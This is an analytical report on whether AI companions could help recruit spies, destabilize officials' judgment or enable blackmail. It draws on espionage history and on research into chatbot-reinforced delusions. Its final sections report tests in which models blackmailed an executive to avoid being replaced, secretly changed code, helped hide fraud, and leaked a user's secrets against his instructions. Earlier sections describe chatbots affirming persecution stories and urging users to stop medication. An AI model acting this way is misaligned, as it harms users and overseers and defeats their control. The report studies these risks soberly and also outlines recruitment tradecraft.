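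In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a London warehouse holding aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. According to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), British investigators found that the three did not know they were working for Russia. Their 20-year-old organizer, Dylan Earl, did know. Sahuquillo wrote that the Russian paramilitary group Wagner had reached Earl through Telegram, but ICCT lists his group among those that approached Russian intelligence themselves. If ICCT is right, Earl was already willing to work for Russia and used the app to offer his services.

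Pay in the Iranian and Russian cases varied with the task and the recruit.

| Task | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Filming missile damage for Iran | 100 shekels (about $27) a video | Ynet |
| Watching a researcher's home for Iran | $400, with $3,000 more promised for locating him | The Jerusalem Post |
| Supplying invented military documents to Iran | More than 100,000 shekels | OECD |
| Filming vandalism of British mosques for Russian-backed channels | £100 offered | ICCT |
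| Burning a British police vehicle for the same channels | £2,500 offered | ICCT |
| Traveling to another country to carry out an attack for Russia | Usually a few hundred euros | ICCT |
| More ambitious attacks by committed supporters of Russia | Often several thousand euros | ICCT |

Fondren, who held a Top Secret clearance, sold his papers for no more than many of these amateurs earned. Kuo got better access through a friend, not by paying more, and that friendship had taken years to become useful.

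We can't calculate an arrest rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many people did a job and were never caught. Israeli police had most of their suspects in custody in May 2026 but believed others were still at large, according to Fox News. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators, ICCT noted. The known recruits, like the known American spies, may be less careful than the rest.

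### From persuasion experiments to prison sentences

Participants in the persuasion trials were asked for nothing riskier than a signature or a small donation, whereas Bergersen risked and received years in prison. An experimenter can't ethically ask people to commit a serious crime, so the claim that such persuasion could lead to betrayal is an inference. The trials do not show how quickly an AI's influence would shrink as the requested action became riskier.

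The trials could also understate the danger, because they report average effects and a recruiter does not need to persuade the average person. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one person in 10,000 would pass on secrets after a long exchange of messages. A trial with 2,000 participants would have about an 82% chance of including nobody like that, and the researchers might conclude that the messages were harmless. But a service that contacted the 35,000 Australians whose profiles indicated sensitive access could expect to find three or four such people. Iran's mass messaging also depends on contacting enough people to find the few who will agree.

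Recruiters may also do less persuading than outsiders think. In *Red Flags Reimagined*, LeTellier (2023), a former CIA officer who recruited about a dozen sources, found that many had already decided, consciously or not, to do anything that would improve their situation. "I only needed to be at the right place," he wrote, with the right offer at the right time. He concluded that he should watch for signs of this readiness and wait for an event that would move the person to act. This is one officer's recollection of his successes, and people who betray their employer may prefer to say that they had already made up their minds. If he is right, the persuasion trials tested a less important skill than recognizing who is ready and when to approach them.

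The gradual escalation from small tasks to serious ones has two possible explanations. Hanging flyers might make a person more willing to burn a car, because he has started to see himself as someone who does such work. Or the tasks might act as a filter, in which people who would never burn a car drop out and the handler keeps the rest. The woman in Eilat who refused to film the base fits the second explanation, but the cases cannot settle the question. The answer matters for AI companions because one that escalates slowly could make many of its users willing to act if small steps change people, but could only find the few who were already willing if small steps filter them.

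Most of the AI's effect on opinion also faded within months, whereas Bergersen supplied information for almost a year and Fondren for more than three years. But Kuo kept returning with new requests and rewards, while participants in those trials had only a single conversation with the AI.

### What a companion could plausibly achieve now

Unwitting disclosure is plausible with companions already on the market. Many users confide in chatbots about work, and a controller can read what they write. Loyalty and fear of prison do not protect a user who does not realize he is disclosing information to the controller. No public case shows a spy service obtaining a secret this way, but today's companions have the abilities it would require.

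An AI that pretends to be human could plausibly get someone to knowingly disclose a secret under a false belief. Slater and the women contacted on Facebook dealt with people they knew mainly or entirely through messages, and in the scam experiment an AI won more trust than a human did. But it is only an inference that an AI could have managed those relationships from beginning to end. Getting a secret would be harder for a companion that is openly artificial, because its user would need to believe that disclosure would benefit some person or cause.

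The evidence for deliberate betrayal is much weaker. Written messages and a little money can get someone to photograph a naval base or burn a warehouse, but the people who did so were mostly poor, young or already involved in crime, and few had special access. None of these cases shows a simulated friendship, without money or an existing grievance, turning a loyal official against his country. A companion could more plausibly find someone already close to betrayal.

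Deliberate sabotage by an operator is even less likely, since he might endanger his own colleagues and a few hundred dollars would be a weak incentive. But an operator who is no longer thinking clearly can do great damage without betraying anyone.

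## Destabilizing a person's judgment

Some security services have deliberately set out to cloud a person's judgment, by interfering with the target's friendships, career and confidence.

### Zersetzung and the FBI's letters

The Stasi called its method Zersetzung, German for "decomposition." By the mid-1970s, the West was watching East Germany more closely. The country's rulers still wanted to persecute dissidents, but less openly and brutally, according to LAkD (2025), the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the Communist dictatorship. Under a 1976 directive, officers were to provoke, exploit and deepen conflicts among the state's opponents.

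Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi, made the method official procedure in *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”* (1976), which set criteria for opening a case against someone and explained how to gather material. Officers then damaged the target's reputation, arranged setbacks at work and spread suspicion among friends. Students at the Stasi's law college learned "operational psychology" from a manual of about 50 pages, according to The Wall Museum in Berlin.

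This took a lot of labor. Officers had to watch the target and find informants nearby, and they often needed an employer or acquaintance to play a part. By 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and an even larger network of informants. Some victims lost friends, jobs or their health and learned why only when they read their files after 1990. The files record what officers did, but it is much harder to tell from them how often it worked, because the dictatorship also put the targets under pressure in other ways.

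The FBI used some of the same methods in a democracy. Under COINTELPRO, its covert campaign against domestic political groups, agents sent anonymous letters intended to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and falsely labeled members of a violent group as police informers. The techniques came from wartime counterintelligence. *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, from the Church Committee's Senate investigation in the 1970s, covers five such programs and reports that the FBI ignored legal restrictions.

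The FBI could not control how its targets reacted. In late 1964, it mailed Martin Luther King Jr. a tape and an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself, but a few months later he led the marches from Selma.

Both services mainly influenced the people around the target. Someone who controls an AI companion cannot make a boss or spouse behave differently, but may be able to change how the target sees them without an informant in the office. Research on AI-associated delusions bears on whether software can do this well enough to impair someone's judgment.

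### How a delusion can grow in conversation

Suppose a technician mentions to a chatbot that a colleague may be following him. The chatbot praises his instincts and suggests what the colleague might want. The next night he returns with what he takes to be new evidence, and because the earlier exchange is now part of the chatbot's input, the chatbot treats the surveillance as a fact. As the technician becomes more certain, the chatbot's replies also assert the surveillance more firmly.

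*Technological folie à deux* (2025) calls this bidirectional belief amplification. A folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In its more than 300 simulated conversations, the user's paranoia increased the chatbot's, and vice versa. Software also played the users, so the simulations show how one small model, GPT-4o-mini, adapted to paranoid messages, but very little about how people would respond.

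*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for the same loop in more than 390,000 real messages from 19 people's delusional conversations. The users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The paper compares the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. The study included only people whose conversations had gone badly, so it cannot show how often a chatbot does not build on a strange idea.

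A person may not have to be irrational to fall into such a loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability. In the model, even this user could become confident in something false when the chatbot was sycophantic.

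A simplified example with invented numbers shows how repeated agreement can make a person confident in a suspicion. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleague is spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, and he treats each agreement as independent, so each one doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, or about 78%, and after seven the probability is about 93%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, its agreement is not evidence and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 9.

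Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies in their model, and neither eliminated the problem. The first was to prevent the chatbot from making false claims, but a chatbot can still mislead by selecting only the true facts that favor the user's view. The second was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The model's user is idealized, but the result is a reason to doubt that a warning in annual security training would be enough.

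Sycophancy may also be too narrow an explanation. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that it is a risk but objects that most accounts focus on how chatbots confirm particular beliefs. As a user trusts the chatbot more, his whole system of beliefs can drift away from the world he shares with other people. Correcting one false belief may then do little to help him, because he no longer trusts the people who would correct it.

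### What clinicians have found

The clinical evidence consists mostly of individual cases. The best documented comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescription stimulant, but had never had psychosis or mania.

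After 36 hours awake on call, Ms. A began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him. But during a second sleepless night it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, then said, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

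She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication. The delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, gone back to the stimulant and lost sleep while traveling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and it had done little to encourage the delusions. Pierre and colleagues concluded from her chat logs that the chatbot had helped form the first delusions, but they acknowledged that the relapse suggests its role might have been more coincidental than causal.

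Other patients had been ill before, or had also taken drugs. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 41-year-old man who developed delusions of persecution and grandeur after long use of AI at work. He was barely sleeping, was taking hormone supplements and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot also contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who spent most evenings alone with a chatbot while his treatment was having little effect.

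A study of medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center gives a better idea of how common such cases are. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), researchers found psychosis linked to chatbot use in 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, or 0.013%. The chatbot worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the subject of the delusion in another 21%, but it rarely set off new symptoms.

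The true number may be higher. The researchers searched the records for AI keywords such as "ChatGPT", so they would have missed patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up only a little over half of the study period, but chatbot use was also growing quickly, so the timing alone does not show that GPT-4o was responsible.

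Of the 28 people, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis. This may be the most important figure for people who protect staff, because a check of psychiatric history would probably have missed many of these cases. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them especially vulnerable to a chatbot that offers answers.

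OpenAI's estimate is much higher than Vanderbilt's because it measures something different, the share of ChatGPT's users who show signs of a possible mental health emergency in a given week. That share is about 0.07%, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. But these are signs in conversations rather than diagnoses, and many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT.

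Clinicians still disagree over how often chatbots cause delusions rather than worsen them. An expert interviewed by Harvard Gazette (2026) warned that media reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. The expert added that people in these cases often stay up all night and isolate themselves, which could push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) also treats causation as unproven. It notes that most reported delusions are grandiose, though some involve persecution. Heavy chatbot use could itself cause the sleep loss, so chatbots and these other factors could both contribute.

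Chat logs might show which came first, but outside researchers can rarely get them. So a team at MIT Media Lab had chatbots play the users in simulations based on 18 publicly reported cases.

### How newer models respond

If sycophancy drives the loop, less sycophantic models should be safer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another AI model then judged whether the reply showed behavior linked to delusions.

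| Model | Replies with delusion-linked behavior, such as endorsing the belief | Replies with relationship behavior, such as expressing romantic feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The original figures are high partly because Moore and colleagues chose harmful stretches of conversation, so the repeat test of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 did much better than that baseline, but every model showed some of these behaviors, and newer or larger models were not reliably safer. The AI judge agreed only moderately with human raters. Each model also wrote just one reply at a time, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed the user's mind.

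Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 behave worse. When its input included 100 more earlier messages, its delusion-linked behavior rose by about four percentage points and its relationship behavior by about six. This matters for AI companions because they are meant to continue the same relationship for months.

A test with a simulated user had a more encouraging result. Researchers in New York and London wrote a 116-turn conversation for "Lee", an invented user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. Responses from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation lengthened, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. When Lee asked for help writing to his family, Gemini's reply included a warning that they might try to medicate him and that this "would threaten us".

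Lee was clearly unwell, which may have made it easier for the safer models to respond well. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) was subtler, sending 15 models the same 30 daily messages from a stressed, sleepless man whose questions about technology slowly became more suspicious. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day. Because the script was fixed, the models' advice could not change the man's condition.

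The subject of a conversation can matter as much as its length. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o's harmful behavior outweighed its helpful behavior in all five conversations about conspiracies, but in only two of five about mania or psychosis. GPT-5 handled both subjects more consistently but behaved much more like GPT-4o in open-ended intellectual discussions. Models may therefore be better at recognizing the usual signs of illness than at questioning an idea that sounds reasonable. An intelligence officer's suspicion that a colleague is spying for another country might sound reasonable because some intelligence officers do.

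Progress at the large AI companies also does little to restrain a hostile controller, who can choose a worse model and instruct it to agree with the user.

### What RAND concluded

*Manipulating Minds*, a 2025 RAND report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, examined whether an adversary could use AI to cause psychosis in large populations or chosen individuals. It identified 49 documented cases of what it called AI-induced psychosis. Kiplinger reported that about half of the people in these cases had previous mental health conditions. RAND's summary says that most had either such a condition or earlier delusions, while a minority may have had no previous mental health concerns.

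Treyger and colleagues thought the evidence was too sparse and uneven to estimate confidently how common the problem is. The 49 cases can show that the problem occurs, but they can't show how often, because cases that reach the press or a medical journal are likely to be unusually severe.

The scenarios that RAND's *Manipulating Minds* considered most plausible involved no attacker. Ordinary chatbots would reinforce some users' false beliefs, but the effects would probably be limited in scale and would not be concentrated among people in a position to affect national security. *Manipulating Minds* expressed more concern about an adversary, or a severely misaligned AI, targeting particular people whose impaired judgment could do serious damage. This concern was about how bad the harm could be, and RAND had no example of a successful attack.

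HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* describes a hypothetical attack on an intelligence officer, taken from the report. Besides using a companion, the attacker would also have to cut the officer off from other people, fill their social media feed with conspiratorial material and add subtle propaganda. Like Zersetzung, the attack would have to alter several parts of the target's life at once, though software would do much of the work that once required informants.

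RAND also identified obstacles to such a campaign. Leading AI companies would probably notice it quickly on their systems, many people are not susceptible, and beliefs do not easily turn into actions. According to Kiplinger, people with AI-associated delusions more often stop taking medication or withdraw from others than commit violence.

Violence does happen, however. HSToday describes a 56-year-old Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had agreed that she was trying to poison him. He had a history of alcoholism and other mental health problems, and nobody had set out to manipulate him. The case shows how dangerous a delusion can be when it concerns someone within reach. But such an outcome can be useless to an attacker, who could not have known whom the man would harm.

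### From accident to weapon

To do this deliberately, a controller would need the target to use the companion heavily for weeks or months. The controller would also need to know the target well enough to recognize a vulnerability, and to go unnoticed by the app's staff, the target's family and anyone else who might read the messages. A state that owned a companion app could meet some of these conditions, but someone who had only stolen the logs could not.

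Even then, the result would be hard to predict. Many people used GPT-4o at its most sycophantic, but only a few are known to have developed delusions. If a deliberately harmful companion were 100 times as dangerous as the chatbots in the Vanderbilt study, the rate would rise from 0.013% to 1.3%. This illustration is rough because the study covered psychiatric patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, and probably missed some cases. Still, the low rate suggests that an attack on one particular official would usually fail.

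An attacker who did not care which official was affected would be more likely to succeed. At the same invented rate, a companion used by 1,000 people with clearances would harm about 13 of them. But if 13 people fell ill after using the same app, investigators might trace the illnesses to it.

The attacker could not easily choose what the target came to believe, either. Nobody at OpenAI had planned Ms. A's delusions, which grew out of her grief for her brother. An attacker might reinforce a suspicion the target already had, but would not know whether he would respond by sabotaging equipment, resigning or reporting the suspicion to the security office.

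A severely affected person is also likely to attract attention. Ms. A was in the hospital within hours of the worst messages, and an official in that condition would probably soon lose access to secrets. An intelligence service cultivating a source for information therefore has good reason to keep him well, because he needs to go to work, remember what he hears and behave normally. Destabilization makes more sense if the aim is to remove an expert, disrupt a team or cause one bad decision.

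The warning may still come too late, because a control-room operator can do serious damage in one shift and some people hide what they believe. The 19-year-old patient's parents noticed he was becoming secretive, but adults who live alone may have nobody to notice. A chatbot can also turn a user against people who might help. *Lost in Delusion* includes a case in which a chatbot told a man to stop taking his medication and called his parents dangerous.

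Deniability is probably the attacker's greatest advantage. A doctor treating the target would have no reason to suspect an attack, and investigators might never examine the app. Security staff could also mistake an employee's illness for evidence of foreign interference. In either case, the employee should immediately receive medical care and a temporary break from dangerous work, for their own safety and everyone else's.

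### Lost sleep, withdrawal and misplaced certainty

A person's judgment can deteriorate without a delusion. An operator who talks to a companion until three in the morning may make a mistake at seven because he is tired. This can happen without manipulation, but a controller could also cause it deliberately by prolonging an engaging conversation. Medical reviews of operators check for this kind of fatigue, but most officials and AI laboratory staff have no such review.

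Withdrawal is harder to interpret, because a person who stops having lunch with colleagues may just be busy. He still loses the casual disagreement that might correct a mistake. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users of ChatGPT ended the month less sociable, though the trial couldn't show that ChatGPT was the cause.

Misplaced certainty is the least noticeable of these harms, and researchers have looked for it in ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' view of reality or lead them to let the AI make moral judgments or personal decisions for them.

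The most common serious problem was a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, though it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Claude sometimes affirmed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". It also labeled people it knew only from the user's account as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote complete messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Some users later regretted these messages, in words such as "it wasn't me".

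Those figures are per conversation, so the share of users who ever have such a conversation could be larger. They also measure potential rather than actual harm, because Sharma and colleagues usually could not see what users did afterwards. The problems were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

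Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average. A company that trains its model on ratings may therefore reward some of the behavior it wants to prevent. Moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, though a change in who sent feedback may partly explain the increase.

Suppose a manager at a weapons laboratory asks a companion every evening about a difficult colleague. The companion has only the manager's account, but it concludes that the colleague is dishonest and drafts a message removing him from a safety review. The manager is neither ill nor disloyal, and his certainty about the colleague looks like ordinary office politics. A controller could encourage such a mistake much more easily than a psychosis, and the manager's coworkers would be less likely to notice. No study has tested whether anyone could reliably encourage such mistakes.

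A person can also become convinced that the chatbot itself is sentient and must be obeyed, as one of RAND's hypothetical targets does. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly argued in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and this belief is not in itself a sign of illness. The danger for an employer begins when someone with access to a sensitive system trusts a chatbot's instructions over those of the people responsible for that system.

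## Coercion and blackmail

A person with sound judgment can still give in to a threat, because giving in may look like the least bad choice. The fullest accounts of this come from Cold War embassies, where staff lived far from home and a hostile security service watched them closely.

### John Vassall

John Vassall was a clerk in the Admiralty, the department that ran Britain's navy. In March 1954 he took a post at the British embassy in Moscow. He was 29, gay and, by his own account, desperately lonely. *The Scandalous Case of John Vassall* (Dunton, 2019) draws on government files and Vassall's memoir.

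A Polish employee of the embassy, who secretly worked for the Soviets, got Vassall theater tickets and introduced him to charming Russian men. At a private dinner in a Moscow hotel he became unable to stand, possibly because someone had drugged his wine, and ended up on a bed with three men while others took photographs. In March 1955, Soviet officers caught him with another man and showed him the pictures. They said he had committed a grave crime and threatened to put him on trial and send the pictures to the embassy, the press and his family.

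Sex between men was also a crime in England until 1967. Vassall wrote that he could not approach the ambassador, who was "cold and aloof", or the naval attaché. At first the KGB only asked him which colleagues he liked or disliked. After about eight months of persuasion, he began handing over papers. He went on spying in London, with one long pause, until police arrested him in September 1962. He confessed that night and was sentenced to 18 years in prison.

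Vassall had motives besides fear for his seven years of spying. The KGB also paid him. He rented a flat for £500 a year on a salary of about £700, and the judge said that greed was one compelling reason for what he did. His handlers listened sympathetically to his views on homosexuality and told him he was helping the cause of peace. The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5* describes a 1971 prison interview in which Vassall still admired one of his KGB controllers and valued having been "understood" by him.

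The KGB started with a threat and then became friendly. An AI companion's controller would have to reverse that order, and a threat from the companion would show the user that the friendship was false. The controller could avoid this by making the threat seem to come from someone else, such as a thief who had stolen the logs. Investigators should therefore not assume that the app's owner is innocent.

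### Irvin Scarbeck

In Warsaw, the Polish security police threatened both an American diplomat's career and his partner. Irvin Scarbeck, a second secretary at the US embassy, kept an apartment for a Polish woman, Urszula Discher, and visited her almost every night. In December 1960, several men walked in on the couple in bed and photographed them. Police took Discher away and threatened her with prison and forced prostitution. Two other men told Scarbeck that his career was finished, but they might be able to free her and keep the affair quiet if he gave them information.

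This account comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Irvin C. Scarbeck, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1962), an appeal ruling that relied largely on Scarbeck's own statements. He said he told the men that he would never endanger American security, but he agreed to meet them again. He first gave them unclassified papers. Five or six weeks later he brought a document marked "Secret", which they photographed and returned in about 15 minutes. He also passed on information from two other classified documents.

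Scarbeck repeatedly refused money but eventually accepted about $400 for Discher, which he called a loan. He also asked the men to help her get a passport. She received it in April 1961 and left for West Germany. His meetings with the men ended at about the same time. In June, a State Department security official questioned him, and he signed a confession the same day. A judge sentenced him to three consecutive ten-year terms.

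If Scarbeck had reported the threat in December, he might have lost his job, but he would have stayed out of prison. Reporting it would not have freed Discher, however. An employer can make it safer for its own staff to report a threat, but often can't protect the other people an attacker might hurt.

### Clayton Lonetree

Affection played a larger part in the case of Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow. He began an affair with Violetta Seina, a Soviet employee of the embassy, although the Marine Corps prohibited guards from close contact with Soviet citizens, according to *Sex-for-Secrets Scandal*. She introduced him to "Uncle Sasha", a Soviet agent, and at first Lonetree enjoyed talking to him about home and politics. He later gave the Soviets embassy floor plans and the names of covert American intelligence officers.

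According to Time, Lonetree's lawyer argued that he had merely fallen in love and had given the KGB useless documents in a clumsy attempt to become a double agent. But in *United States v. Lonetree*, the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review pointed to his long admiration for the KGB and noted that he had told a roommate he would have liked to work for it. The ban on contact also put pressure on him, because he could not report the affair without admitting that he had broken the rule, and each further meeting gave him more to hide.

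In December 1986, after the Marines had transferred him to Vienna, he approached an American intelligence officer at a Christmas party and admitted his involvement. A second officer debriefed him over the next ten days and told him that his information would be kept confidential. The two officers then passed his statements to Navy investigators, who took him into custody on Christmas Eve. Both officers testified at his trial.

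The Court of Military Review had found that the second officer made no promises. The United States Court of Military Appeals (1992) disagreed, because the officer had testified that he promised confidentiality. It still allowed the confession as evidence, since the officer was neither in law enforcement nor Lonetree's superior. A court-martial had sentenced Lonetree to 30 years, which the military cut to 25 because he helped assess the damage. He served nine years, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022).

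### A secret, a penalty and no safe way to report

All three men had a secret, expected a severe penalty if it came out, and saw no safe way to tell their employer.

| | Secret | Penalty he had reason to fear | Obstacle to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassall | Sex with men, recorded in photographs | Prison and disgrace | Superiors he felt unable to approach, and laws that made him a criminal |
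| Scarbeck | An affair, also photographed | Loss of his career and prison for his partner | A report would end the secrecy but leave his partner in danger |
| Lonetree | A forbidden affair, then espionage | Military discipline, then a long prison sentence | A report meant admitting that he had broken the rule on contacts |

Coercion is nevertheless rare in the American records, and Herbig found nobody who began spying after 1979 whose strongest motive was coercion. It is also risky for the coercer. If the KGB had published Vassall's photographs, it would have lost its source and alerted the British. The target may also choose to confess rather than continue, as Lonetree did.

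Databases of spies don't show how often blackmail fails, because they omit officials who report a threat immediately and never become spies.

Changes in law and custom have also weakened some threats, although Britain's first response probably made things worse. After Vassall's conviction, the government extended its vetting. Officials were likely to reject a gay candidate for a diplomatic post in Eastern Europe because they feared blackmail. This gave gay diplomats another reason to hide their sexuality, and gave blackmailers another threat. In July 1991 the government announced that homosexuality no longer barred anyone from full clearance. A blackmailer could still threaten to tell a person's family, but the threat to tell their employer had lost much of its force.

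### What AI companions change

Having an AI companion is usually legal and increasingly common, so the relationship itself gives a blackmailer less leverage than the KGB had over Vassall. The danger is in what the user has told the companion, since a leaked record of an affair could be as damaging as a photograph.

Logs may also contain admissions of minor rule-breaking. In the Vassall debate, British prime minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament that even a trivial black-market purchase could make embassy staff vulnerable (Hansard, 1963). A KGB officer had to catch someone making such a purchase, whereas a companion's user might mention taking a work laptop home or failing to declare a foreign trip, and the app would store the admission with its date.

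Disclosures about work are probably the most dangerous, because making them can itself be an offense. Suppose an engineer tells her companion about a classified fault in a radar system. She thinks she is only complaining about a bad week, but whoever controls the companion now has proof that she broke the law. If someone later threatens to expose her, she can't report the threat without reporting herself. The blackmailer can then use her unwitting disclosure to force a deliberate one. An AI laboratory employee who described an unreleased model would have less to fear from prosecutors, but could still lose their job.

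A blackmailer can also invent material. Vassall could not remember exactly what happened at the hotel, but he had no doubt the photographs showed him. Today, someone threatened with an image can say it is fake, whether or not it is. A genuine chat log with a few invented lines would be harder to deal with, because the victim might have to show investigators the real conversation to prove which lines were false.

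Ordinary criminals already threaten to publish people's sexual images, a crime called sextortion. It is hard to establish how often victims give in, because those who pay and those who ignore the threat both have little reason to tell anyone. The FBI advises victims not to pay, because paying rarely ends the demands. Vassall and Scarbeck also found that their first concessions led only to requests for more important papers.

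Sextortion is an imperfect guide to espionage in other ways. Its victims usually face demands for money or more images, and a person who would pay $500 to make a stranger go away might still refuse to hand over a secret document. Criminals with hundreds of victims can expose a few and still profit from the rest, whereas an intelligence service that wants one particular official wastes its effort if it carries out the threat.

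### Models that make threats themselves

In the cases so far, people made the threats. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would make threats on their own. Researchers gave a model a job at a fictional company, with access to messages revealing that an executive was having an affair. The model also received information that the company planned to replace it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors about the affair.

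According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic tested 16 models, and models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases, such as blackmail or leaking information to competitors. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful behavior was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. A real assistant would usually have other options, and Anthropic knew of no real cases of such behavior at the time. The tests showed that models were capable of blackmail, but not how likely it was in ordinary use.

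Anthropic's later research partly supports the objection that the scenario was contrived. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude had treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved the way it had learned AIs behave in fiction. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included little about models acting on their own. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

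That result is less reassuring for companion apps, which give a model another name and often invite it to act out a drama. A model's good behavior under its own name may not carry over fully to a character it plays, though the result does not show that companions blackmail their users.

Training can greatly reduce the problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They also tried training on scenarios similar to the tests. Examples of good behavior alone lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

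A low score on the blackmail test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios like the test.

Newer models have shown other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers. Some models secretly changed code or helped a user hide fraud. Some coached people to disclose confidential information, which is closer to the concern about insiders. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's secrets without permission, though it did not blackmail him. It found evidence of his fraud on his laptop, sent details to a lawyer and later warned his investors, although he had told it to stop.

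Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to find failures, so their results do not show how often such failures happen in real use. The models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. But Lynch and colleagues also described a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a piece of free software, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected.

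That agent could publish on the internet, whereas a companion that can only talk to its user could make a threat but not carry it out. The risk grows if the user gives the companion access to email or social media accounts, as people increasingly do with general assistants.

### Reporting without automatic punishment

The oldest defense against blackmail is for the target to tell the employer first, and it works best early. Vassall had about eight months between the first threat and the first time he handed over papers, and Scarbeck had five or six weeks before he passed on anything classified. An employer could have forgiven much of what they had done up to that point. By the time Lonetree came forward, he had exposed covert officers, and no employer could have promised in a reporting policy to overlook that.

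His case also shows the harm a false assurance can do. Staff who learn that an officer promised confidentiality and then testified in court have good reason to say nothing. Whoever receives a report should promise only what the organization can deliver. The organization could commit in advance not to dismiss anyone merely for having an AI companion, to tell as few people as possible about the report, and to ask what the user disclosed before asking to read the conversations.

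It is uncertain how many people would use such a system. Vassall blamed an uncaring embassy for what happened, but Dunton doubted that more kindness would have saved him, because Vassall had a busy social life in Moscow. An employee with many friends at work may still have nobody he could show photographs like those. People who tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else are unlikely to volunteer it to a security office.

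Colleagues probably can't be relied on to report coercion. Macmillan said that the duty to report one another was distasteful to staff and very difficult to enforce. A colleague may notice that someone is anxious or withdrawn, but is unlikely to know about a threat sent to that person's private phone.

People would probably be more willing to report an actual threat than an embarrassing relationship, because by then they need help and an employer can offer some, for instance by contacting the police and working out what the attacker has. The employer can't stop the attacker from sending the logs to a spouse, but it can remove the fear of losing a job, which may be the part of the threat that would make someone hand over secrets.

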